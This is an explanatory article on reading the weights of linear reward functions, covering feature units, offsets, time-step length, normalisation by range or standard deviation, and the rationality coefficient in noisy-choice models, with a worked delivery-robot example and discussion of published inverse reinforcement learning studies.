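# Reading the weights of a linear reward function: feature units, normalisation and the rationality coefficient

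## Linear rewards, feature weights and noisy choice

A reward function assigns a number to behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers write reward functions to set the goal of a robot or a program. Researchers also infer them from what people do, as a model of what those people want. A linear reward function, one of the simplest kinds, takes a short list of measured quantities (the features), multiplies each by a fixed number (its weight) and adds up the products. For a driving task, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests features such as trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars and peak acceleration in metres per second squared.

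Since there are few weights and each belongs to a named quantity, people try to interpret them. A weight of −5 on one feature and −1 on another can mean that the first matters five times as much, but that depends on how the features were measured and how the weights were obtained. A list of weights doesn't include this information.

### Scoring a trajectory

A trajectory, written ξ, is the full sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards, begin with a reward for each single step, equal to the weights times the features of that step. The weights stay the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the reward of the whole trajectory is

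R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) holds the feature totals along the trajectory and w holds the weights. A designer can also define a feature on the trajectory as a whole, for instance the closest approach to another car, which is no sum over steps. Either way a weight is an amount of reward per unit of its feature.

For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between two routes. Its reward function has two features: path length in metres, with a weight of −0.02 per metre, and the number of seconds the robot spends within 1 m of a person, with a weight of −0.5 per second. Both weights are negative because shorter routes and less time near people are better.

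| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 100 m | 140 m |
| Time within 1 m of a person | 3 s | 1 s |
| Reward from path length | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Reward from time near people | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total reward | −3.5 | −3.3 |

Route B's total reward is higher by 0.2. We can get the same result from the feature difference ψ, which is B's features minus A's. B has 40 more metres and 2 fewer seconds, so w·ψ = −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2. The choice depends only on this difference. If both routes also ended with a delivery worth +10, both totals would rise by 10 and the difference would still be 0.2.

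Shi and Knox give several reasons for using a linear reward, partly following earlier work by Ng and Russell: it is feasible to compute, people can interpret it, and the designer can build any nonlinearity into the features. Another reason is that neural-network rewards typically need tens of thousands of answers from people, according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), and that is a lot to ask of someone working with a robot arm.

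The same paper argues against linearity with a mini-golf game that has eight targets of different value. A linear reward would need something like a separate distance feature for each target, while a nonlinear one could use just the speed and angle of the shot. A weight therefore has meaning only within a particular list of features, and that list may be a poor one. Linear rewards are still used, however. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses one for a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, with features for the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the human and how upright the cup stays.

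### Weights from demonstrations

Designers can set weights by hand, but for a task like highway driving it is hard to know which numbers to choose. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for learning a task from an expert. Their algorithm goes roughly as follows:

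1. Record the expert and compute the average feature totals of the demonstrations, with later steps discounted.
2. Start with an arbitrary policy (a rule for choosing actions) and compute its feature totals too.
3. Find the weights, within a cap on the length of the weight vector, under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
4. Compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 3, until the margin is close to zero.

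When the loop ends, some policy in the collection, or a mixture of these policies, has feature totals close to the expert's. Its reward is then also close to the expert's, whatever the expert's true weights are, provided they are within the cap. This guarantee covers performance only, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the true reward function.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this ambiguity among the field's central challenges. They give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal and so fits every demonstration.

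In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dealt with the ambiguity by using probabilities. Among all distributions over paths whose average features match the demonstrations, they chose the one that shows no further preference between paths. Under that distribution, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(its reward). They applied the method to a problem close to the delivery robot's, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces they collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts (miles of each type of road, number of left turns and so on) and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. They then converted the learned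 weights for turns and road types into seconds, which makes them easier to interpret.

### Weights from comparisons

Some behaviours are too hard for people to demonstrate, such as moving a robot arm with many joints or driving aggressively. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues give these examples in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, and note that people also struggle to put a number on how good a trajectory is. It is easier to show someone two trajectories and ask which they prefer.

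However, each answer gives at most one bit of information. Suppose a perfectly consistent person picks route B over route A. Then w·ψ cannot be negative. If both weights are negative, this means that the penalty for a second near a person is at least 20 times the penalty for a metre of path. Weights of −0.02 and −0.5 satisfy this condition, as do −0.02 and −50. The answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. Further answers rule out more, and much of the research on comparisons concerns which question to ask next.

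Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations and comparisons can both be treated as choices. In a comparison the person picks one of two trajectories they are shown, while in a demonstration they implicitly pick from every trajectory they could have produced. One model of choice can therefore be used for both kinds of data, with a different set of options for each.

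### How noisy choice works

People are not perfectly consistent. They misjudge distances, lose interest, or press the wrong button. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice model (also known as the Boltzmann or logit model, and for two options as the Bradley–Terry model), in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). For routes A and B it reduces to

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ)).

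The rationality coefficient β sets how consistently the chooser picks the option with the higher reward. Its inverse is the temperature.

At β = 0 the reward has no influence, and the chooser picks B 50% of the time. At β = 1 the gap in reward equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better option. A gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and the gap of 0.2 between the two routes gives B only 55%. At β = 10 the chooser picks B 88% of the time. When β is very large, the chooser almost always takes the better option, however small the gap. At β = 100 it would pick route A about twice in a billion choices. Jeon and colleagues note that in this limit the model reduces to the hard constraint of the previous section, where each choice rules out all weights inconsistent with it.

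The amount of noise at β = 1 depends on the scale of the rewards. Here it describes a nearly random chooser because the two routes differ by only 0.2, but it would describe a very reliable one if they differed by 20. Experimenters can therefore adjust the noise by rescaling the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the true reward for its simulated choosers until the average choice probability reaches 0.9, which makes the amount of noise comparable across environments with very different reward scales.

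β also determines how much a learner can infer from one choice. A learner might compare the running example's weights with a rival pair, −0.02 per metre and −0.1 per second, under which route A is better by 0.6. At β = 1, the probability of choosing B is 55% under the example's weights and 35% under the rival pair, so a choice of B is weak evidence for the example's weights, favouring them by a factor of about 1.6. At β = 10 the factor is over 350, and the same choice is close to decisive.

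Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The formula is the maximum-entropy distribution under that assumption, and a wider margin means a lower β. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the formula assumes nothing further about the person. Whether people err in this way is an empirical question. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues instead use the probit, which adds Gaussian noise to the difference in reward. The probability of choosing the better option is then the probability that the noise doesn't reverse the sign of the difference, and the spread of the noise plays the same role as the temperature.

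A single β also implies that the chooser attends equally to every feature. Merker and colleagues drop this assumption and give each feature its own coefficient. If the chooser overlooks a feature, its coefficient is zero and it does not affect the choice. For the delivery robot, with a coefficient of 1 on path length and 0 on time near people, the chance of picking B falls from 55% to 31%. The chooser's weight on time near people is still −0.5, but a learner who assumed full attention would infer from the answers that the chooser minds closeness less than they do.

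### Reading weights as importance

Robotics papers commonly describe learned weights as measures of importance. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) write in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that answers to preference questions are used to learn "weights that indicate the relative importance of each feature". Abbeel and Ng likewise describe the weight vector as the relative weighting of the things a driver trades off.

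Reading the weights as the importance of each feature is often a fair shorthand. Katz and colleagues use four hand-coded driving features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and collision avoidance), normalised to a similar magnitude and designed so that a higher value is always better. This removes some obvious ways to misread the weights. Their study also shows how much the weights depend on which features are included. When they added one learned feature to the four, predictions of people's choices improved for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. For those 14 people, the original weights had given the relative importance of features in an incomplete list.

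Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment is a better warning, because the features being compared are all of the same kind. The simulated highway had three lanes, and a feature for each lane marked whether the car was in it. One of the authors demonstrated a style of staying in the middle lane and ignoring all other cars. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right lane. The driver spent no time in the left or right lane, and nothing in the style ranks one below the other, so the weights don't show that the driver disliked the right lane nearly twice as much as the left. The difference probably comes from step 3 of the algorithm, where the weights point from the feature totals of earlier policies towards those of the expert. A lane that the earlier policies used a lot therefore gets a large negative weight. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory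 guarantees nothing about the weights, although they find that the values generally make intuitive sense.

The delivery robot's weights, by contrast, are correct by construction, but it is still unclear how to read them. The weight on time near people is 25 times the weight on path length, but path length contributes more to the score on both routes, with −2.0 against −1.5 on route A and −2.8 against −0.5 on route B. Time near people makes the larger difference between the routes, because route B's 2 fewer seconds raise its score by 1.0 and its 40 extra metres lower it by 0.8. If path length were recorded in kilometres, its weight would be −20, which is 40 times the weight on time near people, and the robot would make all the same choices.

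The claim that "the larger weight matters more" needs a definition of "matters", because a feature can contribute most to a route's score and still be outweighed when two routes are compared. It also needs weights whose sizes reflect the chooser, but a feature's unit, the algorithm that produced the weights and the chooser's attention can each change the numbers or their effect. The coefficient β may do so too, because it multiplies every weight in the formula for P(B).

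## How units change a weight

Converting the robot's path length from metres to kilometres multiplied its weight by 1,000 and left all of its choices as they were. The same holds for any feature and any conversion factor. Suppose a new unit multiplies every value of feature i by a positive number dᵢ, such as 0.001 for metres to kilometres. Dividing that feature's weight by dᵢ compensates exactly. In matrix notation, with the conversion factors on the diagonal of a matrix D and zeros elsewhere, φ becomes Dφ and w becomes D⁻¹w. The reward is then

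(D⁻¹w)·(Dφ) = Σᵢ (wᵢ/dᵢ)(dᵢφᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ = w·φ.

Every trajectory therefore keeps its reward. The noisy-choice model compares options only by their rewards, so for any given β the choice probabilities also stay the same. A policy's expected reward is an average over the trajectories it produces, so the best policies don't change either.

| | In metres | In kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Path length, routes A and B | 100 m, 140 m | 0.1 km, 0.14 km |
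| Weight on path length | −0.02 per m | −20 per km |
| Weight on time near people | −0.5 per s | −0.5 per s |
| Reward from path length, A and B | −2.0, −2.8 | −2.0, −2.8 |
| Larger weight | time near people, by a factor of 25 | path length, by a factor of 40 |
| Distance that offsets 1 s near a person | 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 m | 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 km = 25 m |

The ranking of the two weights reverses, while the trade-off stays at 25 m per second of exposure.

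### Any ranking is possible

If no weight is zero, we can put the weights' magnitudes in any order by choosing the units. Let t₁, …, tₖ be any positive numbers, and let dᵢ = |wᵢ|/tᵢ. The new weight wᵢ/dᵢ then has magnitude tᵢ and the same sign as wᵢ. The t's can be in any order, or all equal. For the robot, measuring path length in units of 50 m and time near people in units of 2 s makes both weights −1.

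Even a choice between ordinary units can change the weights greatly. In Shi and Knox's driving task, minutes and cents would be just as natural as seconds and dollars, but switching to them would multiply the weight on trip duration by 60 and divide the weight on trip cost by 100. The ratio between the two weights would change by a factor of 6,000. If weights represent "the importance of each feature to the human", a reading also found in *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), then changing the units alone could make a person care thousands of times more about time relative to money.

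Three things survive a change of unit:

- the sign of a weight
- whether a weight is zero
- the product of a weight and its feature, and so also the amount that each feature contributes to the difference between two options.

Changing a feature's units does not change the sign of its weight, because conversion factors are positive. The sign does depend on how the designer defined the feature. For the same preference, the weight on "distance kept from people" and the weight on "closeness to people" have opposite signs. In their default setup, Shi and Knox allow only non-negative weights, which assumes that the designer has defined every feature so that more is better.

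Trade-offs in physical units also stay the same when the feature units change, and they are often easier to check than weights. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated how many kilometres a car would have to drive per collision for driving to have the same expected reward as staying parked. For all nine, this distance was no longer than the paper's rough estimate of how far a drunk 16–17-year-old in the US drives per collision, though one of the reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. This would be hard to notice from the size of a collision penalty alone.

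The identity applies to a given reward function. A learning algorithm that receives Dφ instead of φ will not necessarily return D⁻¹w. Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argue in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm holds only if the features have the right scale.

### Squares and compound units

The conversion factor dᵢ depends on the power of the unit in the feature, so two features computed from lengths can have different factors. Suppose the robot has a third feature, the square of its largest distance from the corridor's centre line, with a weight of −0.3 per square metre. Going from metres to centimetres multiplies this feature by 10,000 but path length by only 100. In metres, the weight on squared distance is 15 times the weight on path length. In centimetres, the two weights are −0.00003 and −0.0002,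 so the weight on path length is almost 7 times the weight on squared distance. The ranking reverses even though both conversions are correct.

Changing the unit of time can alter the relative weights of driving features, because many of these features contain time to different powers. Huang, Lv and Wu (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned separate weights for individual drivers on a US highway. Their seven features include the gap between actual and desired speed (m/s), acceleration (m/s²) and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (m/s³). Measuring time in minutes would divide the weights on these three features by 60, 3,600 and 216,000, so the weight on jerk would shrink by a factor of 3,600 relative to the weight on the speed gap. Huang and colleagues avoid this effect by normalising all their features.

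### Yes-or-no features

A binary feature is 1 if something happens and 0 if not, so it has no unit to convert. Its weight is the reward for the event happening once. This makes binary features easier to compare with each other, but an event that rarely happens can still have a large weight. Suppose the robot's weights are −3 for blocking a doorway, which happens on 1 delivery in 100, and −0.2 for using the lift, which happens on every second delivery. Blocking doorways then lowers the reward by an average of 0.03 per delivery, and using the lift lowers it by 0.1. On any single delivery where the robot would block a doorway, though, doing so lowers the reward by the full 3.

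Summing a binary feature over time also gives it a unit. For example, "within 1 m of a person" is true or false at any moment, but its total over a route is measured in seconds or time steps.

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a non-binary feature can always be replaced with a larger number of binary ones. The weights are still ambiguous after this change. If the designer replaces path length with a set of bins (0–10 m, 10–20 m and so on), every route falls into exactly one bin. Adding 5 to the weight of every bin raises the score of every route by 5 and changes no choice, but it turns many of the weights from negative to positive. Only the differences between the bins' weights are meaningful here, so the sign of each weight is arbitrary.

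### Adding a constant

Some units differ by an offset as well as a factor. A temperature in kelvin is the temperature in Celsius plus 273.15. For a feature of the whole route, such as the motor's peak temperature, the offset adds the same amount to every option's reward and cancels out when the chooser compares them.

When the robot records a feature at every step, the offset accumulates. Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s, so route A takes 100 s and route B takes 140 s. It reads its motor temperature once a second, the weight is −0.0001 per degree, and the motor stays at 40 °C on both routes. In Celsius, the readings lower route A's reward by 0.40 and route B's by 0.56, so B's lead falls from 0.2 to 0.04. In kelvin, each reading is 273.15 higher. Route B has 40 more readings, so the change to kelvin lowers its reward by 1.09 more than route A's, and route A is then better by 1.05. A kelvin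 and a degree Celsius are the same size, so no conversion factor applies to the weight.

Changing another weight can sometimes cancel the offset. At 1 m/s the number of readings equals the number of metres, so adding 0.0273 to the weight on path length, which changes it from −0.02 to +0.0073, restores all the original rewards. The robot behaves as it did before, but someone reading the weights would think it is rewarded for taking long routes.

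The offset is harmless if all options have the same number of steps. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, states the same condition for constant shifts in reward. Trips that end on arrival, like the robot's deliveries, don't meet this condition.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a more drastic example. In a simple grid world, an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest path there. If the reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

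Comparisons between equally long pieces of behaviour can't reveal which of the two rewards is correct, because the constant adds the same amount to both sides. Knox and colleagues report that, with both simulated and human answers, the standard method of learning from such comparisons did catastrophically badly in grid worlds of this type unless they added a fix. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat every episode as continuing forever after it ends, with a reward of 0 at each further step. This sets the zero point, because an ordinary step can now be better or worse than having finished.

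### Time steps

The length of a time step is also a unit, although people rarely list it as one. Suppose the robot counts the steps it spends within 1 m of a person. With 1 s steps, the count is 3 for route A and 1 for route B. With 0.1 s steps, the counts are 30 and 10, so the weight must change from −0.5 to −0.05 per step to keep the rewards the same.

If a designer shortens the steps but keeps the weight at −0.5, the robot avoids people more strongly. Route A now scores −17 and route B −7.8, so B's lead grows from 0.2 to 9.2, and one second near a person counts as much as 250 m of path instead of 25 m. Path length doesn't change, because each shorter step covers a tenth of the distance. Changing the step length rescales features that record a level at each step (near a person or not, current acceleration), but not features that record an amount added during the step, such as metres travelled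 or energy used.

Huang and colleagues score a driver's trajectory by adding up its features at 0.1 s intervals over 5 s, which gives about 50 values per feature. All seven features are levels, so with 1 s steps every total would be roughly a tenth as large. Weights ten times as large would compensate, and the proportions between them would stay about the same. In a reward that mixes levels and amounts, like the robot's, changing the step length would also change the proportions between the weights.

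The obvious fix is to multiply each level by the length of its step before adding up, so that the total is in seconds rather than steps. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) treats the sum of rewards as an approximation to an integral over time, and so scales each reward by the step length. The discount factor, which shrinks the reward of each later step, needs converting as well. In one of the paper's examples, a discount factor of 0.5 per second corresponds to about 0.98 per step of 30 ms. The corrected total is proportional to the ordinary one only when all steps have the same length, in which case both rank trajectories in the same order.

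It is less clear whether the scaling helps a program learn. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) scales rewards by the step length, unless the environment already does so, as part of a method that seems more robust to changes in the step length. But *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) reports that, on control tasks and a trading task, multiplying rewards by uneven time steps made performance worse or no different in most cases. These results are about training and don't affect how to read the weights, since the total still measures time with the scaling and counts steps without it.

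In the models of daily activities that Tran and colleagues review, a step can be one decision, such as going to a shop, rather than a fixed stretch of time. Counting steps then gives the number of visits, and getting the time spent requires weighting each visit by its duration. Similarly, if the robot logged its surroundings once per junction, "steps near a person" would count junctions near a person.

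A reader needs to know the length of the time step to convert someone else's weights, but publications often omit it. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail for their review of self-driving rewards. Only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, and the researchers had to get the details of the other nine from their authors.

### Sums and averages

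A designer might try to remove the effect of step length by averaging each feature over the route instead of summing it. This is just a change of unit if all routes take equally long, because it divides every total by the same number. If routes differ in duration, their totals are divided by different numbers, and rescaling the weights cannot compensate.

A third route, C, is 400 m long and brings the robot within 1 m of a person for 4 s. It is worse than route A on both features and scores −10 against A's −3.5. At 1 m/s, however, the average exposure is 3/100 = 0.03 on route A and 4/400 = 0.01 on route C. The average path length per second is the robot's speed, which is the same on every route, so the weight on path length no longer affects the choice of route. With the original weights, the averages give route A a score of −0.035 and route C a score of −0.025. The robot now prefers C, and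 it could raise its score further by driving in circles through an empty corridor, which would lower its average exposure.

A designer may want averages, for example if the goal is a low rate of disturbance during a fixed shift. But the meaning of "−0.5 on time near people" depends on whether the feature is averaged, and a reader can't tell that from the weight alone.

### Non-linear transforms

So far, a correct conversion has multiplied a feature by the same number for all trajectories. Nonlinear transforms, such as taking logarithms, clipping at a maximum or using a function like exp(−d²), change the reward function itself, and no adjustment of the weight can undo them.

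With path length in metres, lengthening a route from 100 m to 140 m lowers the reward by 0.8, as does lengthening it from 1,000 m to 1,040 m. If the designer replaces path length with its natural logarithm and sets the weight to −2.38, the first increase still lowers the reward by 0.8, but the second lowers it by only 0.09. The weight also no longer depends on the unit of length, because switching from metres to kilometres only subtracts log 1,000 from the feature. This constant cancels out when comparing whole routes by the logarithm of their length, but it accumulates like any other offset if the robot takes a logarithm at every step.

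**Clipping.** Suppose the designer caps time near people at 2 s, perhaps to stop one crowded corridor from dominating the score. Route A's 3 s then count as 2 s, route B's advantage on this feature halves to 0.5, and A becomes better by 0.3. Doubling the weight to −1 would restore the original gap between A and B, but a route with 10 s near people would still get the same penalty as A.

Huang and colleagues describe the risk of hitting the car in front as exp(−h²), where h is the time headway in seconds (the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed). The feature is 0.37 at a headway of 1 s, 0.018 at 2 s and close to zero at 3 s. This is a reasonable shape for risk, since an extra second helps a lot when the cars are close and hardly at all when they are far apart. The feature has no unit, but its value depends on the unit used for h. If someone entered h in minutes and kept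 the formula, the feature would fall by 0.0008 between 1 s and 2 s, and by 0.0014 between 2 s and 3 s. The second drop would be larger than the first, instead of about a twentieth of its size, and changing the weight could not restore the original ratio. The correct conversion is to write the feature as exp(−(h/1 s)²) and convert the 1 s along with h.

The weight on risk depends on the choice of 1 s, which sets how quickly risk fades with distance. Huang and colleagues normalise all features to between 0 and 1 to cancel out their units and scales, then mark the three most important weights for each driver in red. They conclude that lowering risk is critical for most drivers. Normalising removes the effect of using metres and seconds in the speed and jerk features, but not the effect of choosing 1 s. With 2 s instead, the weights on risk could well have been different for the same drivers.

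## Normalising features by range or standard deviation

Normalising a feature converts it to a unit that comes from a dataset instead of a physical standard. The usual methods are:

- Min–max scaling: subtract the feature's smallest value in the dataset, then divide by its range (the largest value minus the smallest). Every value in the dataset then lies between 0 and 1.
- Z-scoring: subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation. A route with a path length of 1 is then one standard deviation longer than average.
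- Division by a reference value: divide by the largest value in the dataset, or by a number that the designer picks, such as 100 m.

Each method divides the feature by a number, so multiplying the weight by the same number leaves every choice unchanged. Min–max scaling turns a weight w into w × range, the range-normalised weight. Z-scoring turns it into w × standard deviation, the standardised weight, and division by a reference value c turns it into w × c. The subtracted minimum or mean is an offset, like the one between Celsius and kelvin. It does not affect choices when whole-route features are normalised, but it accumulates if the robot normalises its readings at every step.

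### The same preferences in two buildings

Suppose a company uses the delivery robot in a warehouse and a clinic, with the same weights of −0.02 per metre and −0.5 per second near a person. Warehouse routes are 50 to 250 m long and bring the robot near people for 0 to 4 s. The clinic is smaller and more crowded, so its routes are 50 to 100 m long and bring the robot near people for 0 to 10 s.

| | Warehouse | Clinic |
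|---|---|---|
| Range of path length | 200 m | 50 m |
| Range of time near people | 4 s | 10 s |
| Range-normalised weight on path length | −4 | −1 |
| Range-normalised weight on time near people | −2 | −5 |
| Distance that offsets 1 s near a person | (2/4) / (4/200) = 25 m | (5/10) / (1/50) = 25 m |

Path length has twice the weight of time near people in the warehouse and one-fifth the weight in the clinic, even though the preferences are identical and the robot would choose the same way between any two given routes in either building. A reader can recover the 25 m by dividing the weights by the feature ranges, but not from the −4 and the −2 alone.

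A range-normalised weight is the largest difference in reward that the feature alone can make between two routes in the dataset. In the warehouse, going from the shortest path to the longest lowers the reward by 4, and going from no time near people to the most lowers it by 2. Comparing these weights is a reasonable way to judge which feature can make the most difference in this warehouse, but they reflect the warehouse as much as the robot's preferences.

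Dividing a feature by its maximum gives the same weight as min–max scaling only if the feature's smallest value is zero. At a third site, all routes are between 900 and 1,000 m long. Min–max scaling gives path length a weight of −2, because the range is 100 m. Dividing by the maximum gives it a weight of −20, although differences in path length still can't change the reward by more than 2 between any two routes.

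New data can also fall outside the range. A 300 m route in the warehouse would get a normalised path length of 1.25. This is harmless unless the software clips the value to 1, because the robot would then treat the route as no longer than a 250 m one.

### Outliers

The range depends only on the largest and smallest values, so a single odd record can change it a lot. Suppose the warehouse log holds 100 routes, with means of 150 m and 2 s and standard deviations of 50 m and 1 s. One day the robot gets stuck in a group of visitors for 40 s on a route of ordinary length.

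| | Path length | Time near people, before | Time near people, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 200 m | 4 s | 40 s |
| Range-normalised weight | −4 | −2 | −20 |
| Standard deviation | 50 m | 1 s | 3.9 s |
| Standardised weight | −1 | −0.5 | about −2 |

The new record reverses the ranking under both methods, although z-scoring is less sensitive. The weight goes up by a factor of 4 under z-scoring and 10 under range normalisation. A designer could instead use the range between two percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, which one route in a hundred would barely change. That solves the problem of outliers, but readers then need to know which percentiles the designer chose.

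Outliers affect the weights more when features are squared. If each feature is divided by its maximum, one driver who brakes twice as hard as anyone else in the dataset makes the maximum squared acceleration, and therefore its weight, four times as large.

### Rankings of what drivers care about

Huang and colleagues treat each driver's three largest weights on normalised features as that driver's priorities. The data come from a 640 m stretch of US Highway 101, which took each car about 50 to 70 s to cross. The researchers cut each drive into 50 segments of 5 s, which must overlap because the drive is so short. For each segment they generate about 30 alternative trajectories by varying the lane and the target speed (up to 5 m/s above or below the initial speed). They set aside 15 of the 50 segments for testing and use the rest to fit weights for each driver that make the driver's real trajectories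 likely compared with the alternatives.

One driver's weights put speed above comfort, and the model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which the driver did. Another driver's weights made comfort the main concern, and the model gave 88% to staying in the lane.

These predictions are evidence for the reward function as a whole, but not for the ranking of its weights. Dividing a feature by a different number and adjusting its weight to compensate would not change the 75% and the 88%, but it could put a different feature in the top three.

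The ranking therefore depends on which numbers the researchers divided by. Huang, Wu and Lv later revised and retitled *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the last revision, from July 2021, they say that they add up each feature over the trajectory and divide the total by its maximum in the dataset. It is still unclear whether "the dataset" includes the generated trajectories, and whether each driver has their own maxima or shares them with the others.

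Both points could matter a lot. Some generated trajectories end in a collision or force the cars behind to brake, which real drivers mostly avoid. Including these trajectories would raise the maxima for risk and for the braking imposed on others, and so raise the weights on these features. Two drivers with the same preferences can have different top three features if each driver has their own maxima. If all drivers share the maxima, the most extreme of nearly 3,000 vehicles may set the unit for everyone.

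The revised version also uses the car's speed as a feature. Driving 640 m in 50 to 70 s means an average speed of 9 to 13 m/s, so few trajectories can have a normalised speed close to 0, whereas acceleration is close to 0 whenever a driver holds a steady speed. Weights of the same size on both features would therefore overstate how much difference speed can make, as with the 900 to 1,000 m routes.

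Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, use the same kind of normalisation for cars at two roundabouts. They divide each feature by its maximum in the dataset to "assure fair comparison of their contributions". For cars that drive freely, the learned weights are 1 for longitudinal acceleration, 0.363 for longitudinal jerk, 0.14 for deviation from the speed limit and 0.001 for lateral acceleration. They conclude that people care more about longitudinal acceleration.

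The comparison is fair in that switching from metres to feet can't affect it. But all four features are averages of squared quantities, so their maxima are sensitive to a few rough drives. If the largest jerk value in the data had been three times as high, jerk would have had a weight of about 1.09 and ranked first, even with the same preferences.

The ranking of lateral acceleration is more robust to this, because its weight is 1,000 times smaller than the largest one, and no plausible change in the maxima would close that gap. But Wu and colleagues penalise the size of the weights in a way that tends to push a weight to zero when the data provide little evidence for it. The weight of 0.001 may mean that drivers don't mind lateral acceleration, or that the trajectories they could choose from hardly differed in it.

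Sometimes the normalisation is harder to reconstruct. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) learn weights on 12 features for an automated car, separately for straight and curvy roads. They say the car's perception system provides normalised feature maps, but don't explain how the maps are normalised. They write that the weights allow "introspection and reasoning about the segment-specific preference". Their main result doesn't depend on interpreting the weights this way: on a straight test road, the learned weights brought the car 22% closer to a human driver's path than expert-tuned weights did.

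### What scaling achieves

Normalising is useful even if nobody ranks the weights. The result no longer depends on whether someone logged a feature in metres or kilometres, which removes a source of arbitrary differences between datasets, provided that they cover similar situations.

Second, normalising makes learning easier. Algorithms like that of Huang and colleagues update the weights step by step, and the gradient for each weight is the difference between the feature's value in the human trajectories and its average value under the current weights. With raw units, this difference could be 40 for path length and 2 for time near people, so a step size that suits one weight may be too large or too small for the other.

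Third, normalising makes penalties on large weights less arbitrary. The revised version of the highway study subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights from the quantity the algorithm maximises, to discourage extreme values. The robot's squared weight on path length is 0.0004 with length in metres and 400 with length in kilometres, so the penalty would hardly affect the first weight but would shrink the second strongly. After normalising in the warehouse, the squared weight is 16 in either case.

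The penalty still depends on the range. In the clinic, the squared weights are 1 for path length and 25 for time near people, instead of 16 and 4, so the penalty now falls mainly on time near people. With a penalty, the learned weight is only approximately w × range, so dividing it by the range doesn't exactly recover the original preferences. The error shrinks with more data, because a fixed penalty matters less when there are many choices to learn from.

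### Ranges across choices and within one choice

The range over a whole dataset can be much larger than the range in any single choice. Suppose the robot also works on a university campus, where routes are between 50 and 2,050 m long depending on the destination. The range-normalised weight on path length is −40. But the available routes for any one delivery differ in length by at most 40 m, so path length changes the difference in reward between two routes by at most 0.8. Time near people has a range of 4 s both in the dataset and among the routes for a typical delivery. Its range-normalised weight is −2, and it can change the difference in reward by up to 2.

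Path length matters 20 times as much as time near people when the features are normalised by their ranges in the dataset. If they are instead normalised by the range of the feature differences ψ between the options the robot has in each choice, time near people matters 2.5 times as much as path length. The second calculation better explains the robot's behaviour, because most of the variation in path length on campus comes from the customers' addresses, which the robot doesn't choose.

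The highway data have a similar structure. All the alternatives for a segment start from the same speed and position, so their speeds probably differ less than those of cars across the whole dataset. A maximum taken over the dataset does not reflect this smaller variation.

### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Statisticians and social scientists have argued about the same issue for decades. A regression coefficient is the predicted change in an outcome per unit of an input, so its size depends on the input's unit, just as the size of a reward weight depends on its feature's unit. To standardise a coefficient, researchers multiply it by the standard deviation of the input and divide it by the standard deviation of the outcome.

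King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, argues against the practice with an invented study of visits to the doctor. Each apple a person eats per week lowers visits per year by 1.5, and each orange lowers them by 0.25, so one apple does more good than one orange. But if apples cost 50 cents and oranges 5 cents, a dollar buys either two apples, which prevent 3 visits, or 20 oranges, which prevent 5. Both comparisons make sense because they use a common unit, a piece of fruit or a dollar.

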